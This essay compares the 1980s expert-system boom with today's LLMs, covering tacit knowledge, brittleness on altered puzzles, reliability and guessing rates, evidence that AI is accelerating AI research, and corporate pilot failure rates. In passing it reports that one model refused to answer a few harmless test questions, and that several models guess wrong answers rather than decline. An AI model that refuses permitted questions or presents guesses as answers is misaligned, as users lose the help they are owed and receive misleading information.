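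The essay puts Cyc's cost at $200 million, while Communications of the ACM says that Lenat got more than $500 million from an industrial consortium. These figures put the cost of each assertion between $7 and $17, so writing facts down was not impossibly expensive. Cyc ran into trouble at the next stage, when it was supposed to learn by reading. Communications of the ACM suggests that part of the reason was that nobody could build a single consistent knowledge base. Contradictions arise easily. "Unicorns have one horn" and "there are no unicorns" are both reasonable entries, but a program that reasons by strict logic needs a way to determine when each applies.

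LLMs learn from text, which contains patterns that writers follow but can't describe. "Big red van" appears often and "red big van" hardly ever, so the model learns the order of adjectives without anyone explaining it. This avoids Polanyi's problem when a skill leaves enough traces in the training material. It helps less with skills that leave few traces there, such as a plumber's feel for how hard to turn a stuck valve.

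Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, used the phrase "Polanyi's revenge" in a column about AI's turn towards tacit knowledge. People who cite it tend to stress that expert systems failed because so much expertise is tacit. Kambhampati also warned against having AI systems learn everything from data, and said they should still take advice from people who can state it.

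### Are the valuable abilities the ones that rules cannot express?

A paper from March 2026 turns Polanyi's point into a much stronger claim. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, sets out a proof by contradiction, which goes like this:

1. Assume that somebody can fully explain an LLM.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the LLM's behaviour on every possible input.
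3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs.
5. The set of rules therefore can't cover everything that the LLM can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption, so nobody can fully explain an LLM.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of LLMs are exactly those that rules can't capture.

The argument fails because "expert system" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4, from every possible set of readable rules to only the systems people actually built, mostly by interviewing specialists. Those systems were much weaker than LLMs across most tasks, but this doesn't prove that every possible set of rules would be. By the same reasoning, someone looking at XCON's 250 rules in April 1979 could have concluded that no set of rules would ever configure a complicated VAX.

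Step 2 also depends heavily on the meaning of "readable". An LLM runs on a digital computer, so its weights and the arithmetic that uses them already form a complete set of instructions for its behaviour. A person can follow any single step of that arithmetic but can't make sense of the whole. XCON's 6,200 rules were also hard to understand as a whole, though less so. The argument needs a limit on how long or complicated a readable set of rules may be, and the six steps don't include one.

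Even if all six steps were sound, they would show only that some of an LLM's abilities can't be captured by rules, not that these are the valuable ones. DEC thought that XCON's rules saved it tens of millions of dollars a year, and one of the main uses of LLMs is writing programs, which are sets of explicit instructions.

Cheng gives a separate argument for why some knowledge is tacit, using the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. Cook Ding's best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the force he has just used and other factors, each of which depends on the others. Cheng thinks this makes his skill impossible to write down even in principle, however many rules one allows.

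That claim is too strong, because equations routinely describe quantities that all depend on one another. An LLM also computes with numbers of limited precision on a digital machine. But what matters for the history of expert systems is that nobody could get those equations by interviewing the butcher.

Cheng also considers whether an LLM could explain itself, and cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem as an obstacle. The theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove. It doesn't stop a program from printing a complete description of itself, which many short programs do.

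LLMs can do many things for which people tried and failed to write good enough rules, such as holding a conversation on almost any subject. This is a large difference between the two periods, and the counterargument to the 1980s comparison can rest on it without the stronger claims above.

### Where the hand work went

People still wrote most of what LLMs learn from, though usually for some other purpose. Microsoft AI (2026) lists books, academic papers and news among the training material for its model MAI-Thinking-1, and says it chose not to use text generated by language models in the first stage of training. The first two stages gave the model broad knowledge but didn't specify how it should behave. Developers have to specify that later, and for specialised work they need specialists to help.

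To help train a model that gives advice on heating repairs, a heating engineer might write several hundred good answers for it to learn from. The engineer might also write a grading rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers, such as whether the model asked for the pressure reading before recommending a new part. During training, software scores the model's answers against the rubric and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

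The company that uses the model then writes instructions for it, such as never to tell a customer to open a gas valve. It also needs a test suite, a fixed set of questions with known good answers, to rerun whenever something changes.

Rubrics and instructions look a lot like rules, but they don't have to cover every case. XCON was likely to get an order wrong when it lacked a rule, whereas a model given an incomplete rubric relies on everything else it has learned, which is often good enough.

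Specialists can also teach a model by picking the better of two answers, without explaining why it's better. DEC's specialists would have been good at this, since they easily found faults in the early XCON's diagrams. McDermott then had to work out with them what was wrong with the rule and how to change it, a step that isn't needed when a model is trained on people's choices.

Specialists' time is still expensive. When DEC tested XCON in late 1979, a group of six spent about 58 hours checking 50 orders, or nearly 350 person-hours if all six were there throughout. A company that wants reliable advice from an LLM in a technical field has to pay for similar checking.

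An LLM developer can share the cost of training among its customers. If, to use invented numbers, a developer spent $1 billion a year on specialists and had a million business customers, each customer's share would be $1,000. DEC, by contrast, had to pay for XCON's knowledge by itself, and very little of that knowledge would have been useful to anyone else.

Sharing doesn't help with facts that only one company has. An LLM trained on public text would have no information about a disk drive that DEC planned to release the next month. DEC could give the LLM the new manual along with each order, which would be much quicker than writing rules, but somebody would still have to keep the manuals and parts lists correct.

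XCON needed eight to ten facts about each of 420 components. Collecting them took about three person-months because DEC didn't keep them in one place. Wrong component descriptions were later one of the five main sources of reported problems. An LLM working from the same records would have made some of the same mistakes.

Testing hasn't become easier either, and XCON's history shows that test results can be a poor guide to performance in use. XCON made 12 mistakes on the 50 test orders. The team corrected the causes and reran the failed orders, which all came out right. People at DEC then expected that XCON would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly, but from May to December 1980 the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

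McDermott attributed about two-fifths of those problems to mistakes in the input or misunderstandings by the person reporting. The rest were faults in XCON's rules or component data, which affected roughly 24% of orders. The original 12 mistakes in 50 orders also make 24%, if each was in a different order. The close match is partly luck, because the program changed a lot in between. Still, the uncorrected result predicted real performance far better than the perfect score that followed. A company that keeps editing its instructions until an LLM passes a fixed set of questions can overestimate the LLM's performance in the same way.

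When XCON made a mistake, somebody could find the rule responsible, read it and change it. McDermott says all 12 mistakes in the test were easy to fix. An LLM has no single rule to find, and the weights behind a wrong answer also help produce many right ones, so retraining the model to correct one answer can change others. Expert systems had a similar problem with interacting rules, but their developers had a list of rules to look through.

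Many customers can't change the model's weights. They can add an instruction or a document, but the model may still sometimes give the answer it learned in training. The developer also decides when to withdraw a model and replace it with a new one, and every customer then has to check that its instructions still work. Moving XCON to a newer rule language took about four person-months, but its builders could decide for themselves whether the move was worth it.

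For a task like DEC's, the best approach may be a mixture of explicit rules and learned knowledge. A company could have an LLM read the manuals and write the rules, which its staff could then inspect, test and correct. This would follow Kambhampati's advice about knowledge that people can state, and it would remove much of the labour that made XCON expensive.

The need to put general expertise into words before a computer can use it was part of the bottleneck, and that need has largely gone. Companies still have to supply private facts, keep them up to date and pay people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A repeat of XCON's maintenance costs therefore looks unlikely for general work such as drafting and programming, but much more plausible for a company whose answers depend on thousands of facts that only it knows and that change every few months.

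## Narrow and general systems, and how they fail

XCON only configured DEC's computers. Anyone who wanted a program for choosing antibiotics had to start again with different specialists and rules. An LLM comes ready for thousands of uses, a difference that people who reject the comparison with the 1980s often emphasise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces two versions of one model and reports that, before release, the model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, among other things. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

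Expert system shells were also general in a sense, but each customer had to pay to fill one with rules before finding out whether the result was any good. An employee trying an LLM can often get a first idea of how good its results are within an afternoon.

### What a customer needs

Calling LLMs "general" can mix up three qualities. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do. Reliability is how often it gets a task right when somebody repeats the request or changes it slightly. Autonomy is how long a task it can finish alone.

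Breadth mainly benefits the seller. A model that disappoints lawyers may still suit programmers, so the developer doesn't depend on one trade. Breadth also makes it cheap for a customer to try a model on different tasks, but an insurer that wants to process claims needs a model that handles claims reliably, and the model's knowledge of astronomy doesn't help with that.

The longer an LLM's output takes to check, the more reliable the LLM must be to save time. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes, and the employee can instead give it to an LLM, check the result, and redo the task if the result is wrong. If checking takes 10 minutes and the LLM is right half the time, the task takes 40 minutes on average. If checking takes 45 minutes, the same LLM raises the average to 75 minutes, and it would have to be right more than three-quarters of the time to save any time.

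Autonomy matters to customers who want to save labour, because somebody has to stop and pay attention each time a system hands work back. Autonomy depends on reliability. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task correctly.

### Brittleness in expert systems

Expert systems were narrow, and their reliability could drop sharply when a case differed slightly from those the rules covered. Suppose the boiler in the earlier heating program example has plenty of water, but its pressure gauge is stuck at 0.4 bar. The owner saw the low reading and topped up the system last week. The program will conclude that the system is leaking and, since the pipes are dry, advise inspecting the relief valve. None of its three rules covers broken gauges, so it cannot distinguish this case from a real leak.

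John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described a more serious case in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). By his account, Mycin recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of fluid loss long before the two weeks were up. Mycin had rules for choosing antibiotics but none for keeping a patient alive in the meantime. McCarthy presumed that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, so the gap was dangerous only if somebody followed the program's advice without thinking.

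The DEC engineer who commented on *AI memories* met the same problem again in the mid-1990s, in programs that diagnosed faults in computer networks. He recalls that they "didn't know what they didn't know" and gave absurd answers to problems slightly beyond their rules. He worked for a competitor with a different technology, so he may be biased. But he also remembers that the best of these programs could handle only a couple of network changes per second, far too slow for a real network.

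Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames this brittleness on tacit common sense that was never written into the rules. She argues that neural networks are also brittle, but because they can learn shortcuts during training, statistical patterns that give the right answer on familiar examples without capturing what makes it right. Writing in mid-2021, before ChatGPT, she expected the cycle of AI booms and winters to continue.

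### The Monty Hall problem with a few words changed

A famous puzzle about a game show is a good example of such a shortcut. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers the player door 2 instead. Most people think switching makes no difference, but it doubles the chance of winning. The first choice is right one time in three, and in the other two cases the car must be behind door 2.

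ChatGPT explained this correctly when Haigh gave it the standard wording. For his column in Communications of the ACM, he then wrote six versions, each changed by a word or two so that switching doesn't help.

| What Haigh changed | Why switching doesn't help |
|---|---|
| The host offers door 3, which is already open | It has a goat behind it |
| Door 3 reveals the car | Both closed doors hide goats |
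| All three doors hide goats | There is no car to win |
| One door hides a goat and two hide cars | The only goat is behind the open door, so both closed doors hide cars |
| The player wants a goat | Door 1 hides a goat two times in three |
| There are two doors, and the host opens door 2 to reveal a goat | The player's own door must hide the car |

ChatGPT recommended switching all six times. In the last version, switching meant giving up a guaranteed car for a goat the player could already see.

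Haigh concludes that ChatGPT was "just faking" its reasoning. Six questions to one chatbot can't establish that in general, and he doesn't name the model or say whether he repeated the questions. But ChatGPT's answers do show a different kind of brittleness from Mycin's. Mycin had no rule for the cholera patient's loss of fluid, whereas ChatGPT had been trained on so many copies of the original puzzle that it gave the standard answer even when the question ruled it out.

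The problem persisted in newer models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) disguises the Monty Hall problem by adding a lost sheep. One door hides a car, one an ordinary sheep, and one a "golden" sheep whose billionaire owner will pay a great deal to get it back. The player wants the golden sheep and picks a door. The host, who can't tell the two sheep apart, then opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two. It reveals the ordinary sheep.

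Here the player should stay, although the answer from several models was to switch. If the player first chose the golden sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the player first chose the car, the host would have revealed the ordinary sheep only half the time. The player is therefore twice as likely to have chosen the golden sheep as the car, and staying wins it two times in three.

The same study covered eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They averaged 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises but only 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best on the second set, at 84%. Suggesting a wrong answer also lowered scores. The drop was largest, averaging 34%, when the suggestion came with a plausible argument generated by another model.

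People make mistakes on puzzles as well, but often different ones. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after he arrived. Nine models got 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, while 100 people got 50.5% and 80.5%.

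Memorization seems to explain much of this. When given the first 40% of each riddle, some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they could complete this way, and less likely to solve the version without the trick.

These results probably make current models look worse than they are. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to the literal answer for most of the altered riddles. Some earlier tests also used questions chosen because models got them wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used famous puzzles that people had edited to make them trivial. In one, somebody walks along a row of 100 closed lockers and opens every one, and Gemini still gave the original puzzle's answer, 10. The editors had instructions to try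 again if large models answered correctly, so the failure rate on such a set doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions.

*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* finds clear improvement in models that reason at length, but their accuracy still varies a lot between versions of the same simple problem.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

The best evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models attempted every question six times, without access to search or other tools.

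They then calculated two main scores. The first is the share of answers that were right. The second, which is much harsher, is the chance of getting all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model always answers three of the questions correctly but gets the fourth right five times out of six, it has a one-in-three chance of four correct answers to the fourth question, so its score for the group is 33%.

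The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single answers but averaged 86% on consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 percentage points on single answers but by 29.4 points on consistency, partly because it refused to answer a few harmless questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were unusually repeatable. It had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries, and a 97.5% chance of answering correctly all four times, so it nearly always got the same few questions wrong. This is closer to how an expert system fails than to random error. It is also easier for customers to deal with, because testing can reveal a mistake that happens every time.

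Asking a different company's model may not help either. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three questions in the group had only 11 failures combined.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra reasoning hardly helped with those. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A heating company might therefore do better to have customers type in the pressure reading than send a photograph of the gauge. Another 8% of wrong answers resembled ChatGPT's in the Monty Hall problems, in that the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise.

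The test was deliberately unfair to the models. At least one of several older models had to get each question wrong, and at least three of four people had to solve the original question in each group. Individual people still got only 91% of those originals right, so the best models scored higher than they did on questions chosen to be easy for people. Nobody measured how consistent people were over repeated tries. People also made different mistakes from the models, and had more trouble with mathematics and logic than with pictures.

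This brittleness also seems to be shrinking quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% for consistency, and its replacement, Fable 5.2, scored 74%.

### Guessing

McCarthy's cholera case would have been less worrying if Mycin had reported that it couldn't treat the patient. LLMs can decline to answer, but they differ enormously in how often they do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this on factual questions with a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 50% gives 20 wrong answers and declines 20 times.

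The rates in the last column below come from two of the firm's 2026 reports, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The other scores come from Kelly and colleagues. The models' settings may not match exactly between the two tests.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times in a row | Guesses when it can't answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
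| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 50% |

The most consistent model in the table also guesses the most. For a task where a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer, such as telling a customer which gas valve to open, Gemini 4 Argon could be the better choice despite its lower scores on easy questions. Buyers can't learn this from a model's general ranking.

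### Finishing whole jobs

Progress in autonomy has been faster still. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

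No expert system of the 1980s could have attempted most of these freelance projects. But the best model falls short on almost six in ten, so whether it saves a client money depends on the cost of checking its work. A client can judge a short animation by watching it, but checking an engineering drawing may take nearly as long as making one. The projects also come with a written brief, while much office work depends on facts that nobody has written down.

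An AI system can be highly autonomous and still unreliable. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates software tasks by how long they take skilled people. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but an 80% chance only on tasks that take about 70 minutes. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but a customer who needs an 80% success rate can still rely on them only for tasks far shorter than the 50% figure suggests.

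### Models that help build their successors

XCON contributed slightly to its own development by configuring VAX computers, the kind its later version ran on, but it couldn't write rules or design a better inference engine. Cyc never reached the stage of learning by reading, so progress in expert systems depended on how fast people could work. LLMs, by contrast, can write software and run experiments, including those used to develop the next LLM.

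From August to October 2026, a small METR team investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main finding, which was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already rapid.

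The estimate relies on an index that combines many test scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than its competitors do.

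METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but describes this judgement as very uncertain. If the guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check the redacted evidence, though METR was free to publish its overall conclusions.

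In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the findings mean that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her conclusion seems a little too confident based on observed progress alone, because the confidence interval includes values well below two.

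Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He says a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help, less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But one doubling is very little to extrapolate from, and bottlenecks may appear only once other work has become fast. For instance, if programming takes 30% of the time in a research project, making it instantaneous makes the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast.

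Google DeepMind's experience in October 2026 was more like that example. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the company found no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment.

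A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed since the October report, or he may have used the term more loosely, for any help that AI gives with building AI. The October report deserves more weight because it came with measurements, and because a company competing for customers has a reason to make its progress sound self-sustaining.

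Even the lower estimates describe something sellers of expert systems never had. If weak technology ended the 1980s boom, a similar bust would require improvement to stall. METR's evidence makes a stall in the next year less likely for tasks with clear right answers. The evidence is much weaker for messy work, where developers can't easily measure success.

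## What failed corporate pilots show

Companies usually learn how well an LLM handles their own messy work by trying it. The third premise of the 1980s comparison is that these trials disappoint. People who accept this premise often quote a failure rate, but these rates can measure very different things.

Suppose a heating company with 200 engineers gives 10 of them an LLM tool for three months. This is a pilot, a limited trial before the company decides on regular use. If the company then gives the tool to all 200, it has deployed the tool. Continued use means the engineers still use it a year or two later. A measurable return means the company can show savings or extra income greater than what it spent.

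A tool can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The engineers may save ten minutes on every report, but if they earn the same wages and visit the same number of homes, the company's accounts will show only the price of the tool. A pilot that ends without deployment isn't always a failure, since companies run pilots partly to avoid buying tools that don't work.

### Prototypes and working systems in the 1980s

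Phillips does not say what share of the 1980s prototypes went into regular use, but she cites a 1986 study for the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand that helps explain why companies built so many. Most of the financial services executives in the study were "less than enthusiastic" about the future of expert systems, yet a "significant percentage" thought they could not risk staying out. This is some of the clearest evidence that companies acted out of fear. A company that starts a project out of fear may not have a problem for it to solve.

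The best source for actual rates is *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a report by the London consultancy Butler Cox. It gives the results of a survey of the consultancy's members and two surveys by other organisations. The last row of the table is calculated from the rows above it.

| | 104 Butler Cox members, early 1987 | 257 British companies, March 1987 | 203 Japanese companies, April 1986 |
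|---|---|---|---|
| Had a system in use | 13% | 13% | 5% |
| Had a pilot, experiment or system in development | 62% | 25% | 20% |
| Were considering it | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Had not started | 10% | 32% | 30% |
| In use, as a share of companies that had started | 17% | 34% | 20% |

Suppliers gave a similar picture. They told Butler Cox about the progress of 2,036 applications, of which customers were using 234, or about 11%.

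Some of the other projects may have been unfinished rather than failed, and a survey taken on one date can't distinguish the two. Four years before the 1987 surveys, Butler Cox had found only a handful of commercial projects in ordinary businesses, so most of the projects surveyed were probably quite new.

The share of systems in use may also be too high. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an extract from a market report by the research firm Ovum, notes that in mid-1987 many systems that banks had described as operational turned out to be trials. When Ovum contacted 29 leading banks in the second quarter of 1988, 19 had systems in use. Ovum studied 12 of these banks closely, and at least seven had started using their systems within the past year. One French bank had cut its decision time for small business loans from ten days to an hour and a half.

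Other counts are hard to reconcile. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature and found few reports of expert systems in actual use. A later search of publications, *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, found 440 systems in use. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a newsletter's annual review, estimated that several hundred medium-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use. The newsletter's staff called their method "less than scientific".

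Secrecy probably explains part of the disagreement. *Expert systems in UK business*, a survey by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins that began as work for Britain's Alvey programme, found that companies became more secretive as a project came closer to giving them a competitive advantage. The most experienced companies visited had 8 to 12 systems in use, while some famous companies had none. Because d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins chose companies likely to have interesting experience, a typical British company would have had fewer systems.

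Expert systems that went into use often didn't last. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue by telephone and found that only about a third were still thriving in 1992. Most of the others had apparently fallen out of use for managerial rather than technical or economic reasons.

Even a change in the law could end a working system. The start-up Applied Expert Systems built a financial planning program, PlanPower, for Travelers Insurance, which installed it in its offices. Phillips recounts that new tax laws then eliminated the tax shelters Travelers had been selling, and the insurer left that business. The start-up's annual revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million in a day.

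The timing weakens the argument that failed pilots brought down the industry. According to Ovum, the four main shell companies all lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988, just as more of their customers' projects were becoming working systems. Two years later, the Cutter newsletter reported that customers were growing more confident even though several sellers had gone out of business. Both publications depended on interest in expert systems, and both were too optimistic. Ovum expected the industry to grow by more than 30% a year well into the 1990s. But if they were roughly right about customers, sellers can fail even while the number of successful deployments is rising.

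### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known failure rate for generative AI comes from Project NANDA, a group connected with MIT that develops ways for AI agents to work together. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, despite $30–40 billion of investment. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects.

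The claim soon changed in press coverage. Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", a much narrower kind of success than any return at all. It also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, which doesn't match the study's own figures.

The 95% figure comes from the first column of this table, which gives shares of organisations, so it is not really a failure rate for pilots.

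| | Tools for a specific task | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Put them into use successfully | 5% | 40% |

Of every 100 organisations, 40 never looked into task-specific tools, and another 40 looked but didn't run a pilot. The 95% figure includes all 80. Only 20 ran a pilot, and five of those succeeded, so 75% of pilots failed. The same calculation for chatbots such as ChatGPT gives a failure rate of about 20%.

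Task-specific tools had a success rate of 25%. This is similar to the rate for expert systems in 1986 and 1987, when 17% to 34% of companies that had started a project had gone on to use a system. It is the study's best support for the comparison with the 1980s. The comparison does not hold for chatbots, which had a success rate of 80%.

The 1980s surveys only recorded whether a system was in use, but for task-specific tools, Challapally and colleagues required users or executives to have noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. They give no such definition for chatbots, and elsewhere they describe the 40% simply as organisations that report deployment. The stricter standard for task-specific tools may therefore explain some of the gap between them and chatbots.

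The study also defines success as a measurable effect on profit and loss in its summary, and as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance targets in its appendix. According to the appendix, the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. But Challapally and colleagues found that large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, so many successful projects would still have been unfinished by then. They acknowledge that this could make the success rate too low.

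The sample was also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations the researchers interviewed, it represents two or three successes. Even in a random sample of 52, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 16%. This sample wasn't random, and the researchers note that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties may be unusual.

The study's comparison of buying AI tools with building them is just as uncertain. Challapally and colleagues say at one point that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for tools that companies built themselves. Elsewhere, a table presents almost the same two numbers as shares of all deployments, which would explain why they add up to 100%. The researchers saw far more internal projects than external ones, so if the numbers are shares, internal projects were less than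 half as likely as external ones to reach deployment. Either way, the result resembles what happened with expert system shells, which many customers bought but couldn't turn into working systems without help.

The researchers argue that pilots stall mainly because the tools don't remember feedback or adapt to a company's work. They recommend agents with memory, supported by systems such as NANDA, so they had an interest in reaching this conclusion. Their interviewees did complain about these problems, and the diagnosis may well be right, but it would be unwise to rely on this study alone.

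Its results are also getting old. The researchers measured returns six months after a pilot and finished by June 2025, so the pilots had to end by December 2024, and the companies were testing models from 2024. The Remote Labor Index shows that AI agents have since become far better at finishing whole jobs. Better models won't fix every stalled pilot, especially if the tool can't connect to a company's records, but a failure rate from 2024 is weak evidence of how the same companies would do if they tried again.

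The 95% figure is consistent with Senator's figure that 78% of organisations use AI. An organisation counts towards the 78% if one department uses AI for anything, and it can also count towards the 95% if it never tried a task-specific tool. Neither figure measures how many organisations gave up on AI after using it regularly.

### A failed purchase and a popular chatbot

Challapally and colleagues interviewed, among others, a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised tool for analysing contracts. She found its summaries rigid and kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could ask for changes until she had what she wanted. She thought ChatGPT's results were consistently better, even though the specialised tool's seller claimed to use the same underlying model.

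The firm would probably report its official project, on which it spent $50,000, as a failure. Yet the lawyer regularly used much the same technology through a product that cost about $20 a month. In this case, the product built around the model failed. That is evidence that some sellers of specialised tools will lose their customers, which could contribute to a market fall, but it is poor evidence that people will stop using LLMs.

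Her case may be common. Only 40% of the companies in the study had bought an official LLM subscription, but workers at more than 90% of them said they regularly used personal AI tools for work. A single employee is enough to put a company in the 90%, but a count of official projects still misses a great deal of use.

Expert systems had no obvious equivalent. Office workers could afford an expert system shell in the late 1980s, but few found a use for one. By 1990 customers had bought about 60,000 copies of VP-Expert, a shell that cost $249 or less and ran on an ordinary personal computer. According to the Cutter Information Corp. newsletter, most sales of small shells like this were to educational institutions and individuals who wanted to experiment, and the products were still too difficult for people who couldn't program. Johnson and colleagues had already concluded from sales of tools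 priced around $100 that expert systems would not become everyday office software like word processors.

But regular use doesn't prove that the lawyer's firm benefits. She wouldn't rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts because it didn't remember clients' preferences and kept repeating mistakes she had corrected. If employees paste confidential contracts into personal accounts, the firm may also be taking a risk it hasn't measured. And saving an hour on a draft helps the firm only if she does something useful with that hour.

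Companies can measure cuts in outside spending much more easily than time saved by their own staff. The most successful organisations in the study saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing, and some cut their spending on creative agencies by 30%. These savings appear directly in a company's bills. A procurement executive at a drug company, however, asked how to justify a tool that only helped the team work faster. The lack of a measured return is therefore weak evidence that a tool is useless, but it also gives no reason to think the tool is worth its price.

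### How often other projects fail

Ordinary software projects also often go wrong. In 1994 the Standish Group, an American research firm, reported that companies cancelled about 31% of their software projects and completed only about 16% on time, within budget and with all the planned features. Critics dispute these figures, partly because a project that finishes late counts against the success rate even if everybody ends up using the software. But companies kept buying software in enormous quantities, so a high rate of project failure doesn't necessarily lead companies to abandon a technology.

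A 75% failure rate for pilots isn't directly comparable with a 31% cancellation rate, because a pilot is a cheaper and earlier step. If a company pilots four tools at $50,000 each and the one it keeps saves $500,000, three failures out of four are a good result. The same rate would be disastrous if each attempt cost as much as a large software project. Senator notes that 1980s AI projects also failed for the same non-technical reasons as other software, which makes it harder to blame expert systems themselves for all the abandoned prototypes.

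Returns can also take a long time to appear. American factories began installing electric motors in the late 19th century, but much of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their factories to make use of the motors. Slow returns in the first few years don't show whether a technology will eventually succeed, however. Supporters of AI like examples such as electricity because it succeeded, but many technologies with disappointing early results never did much better.

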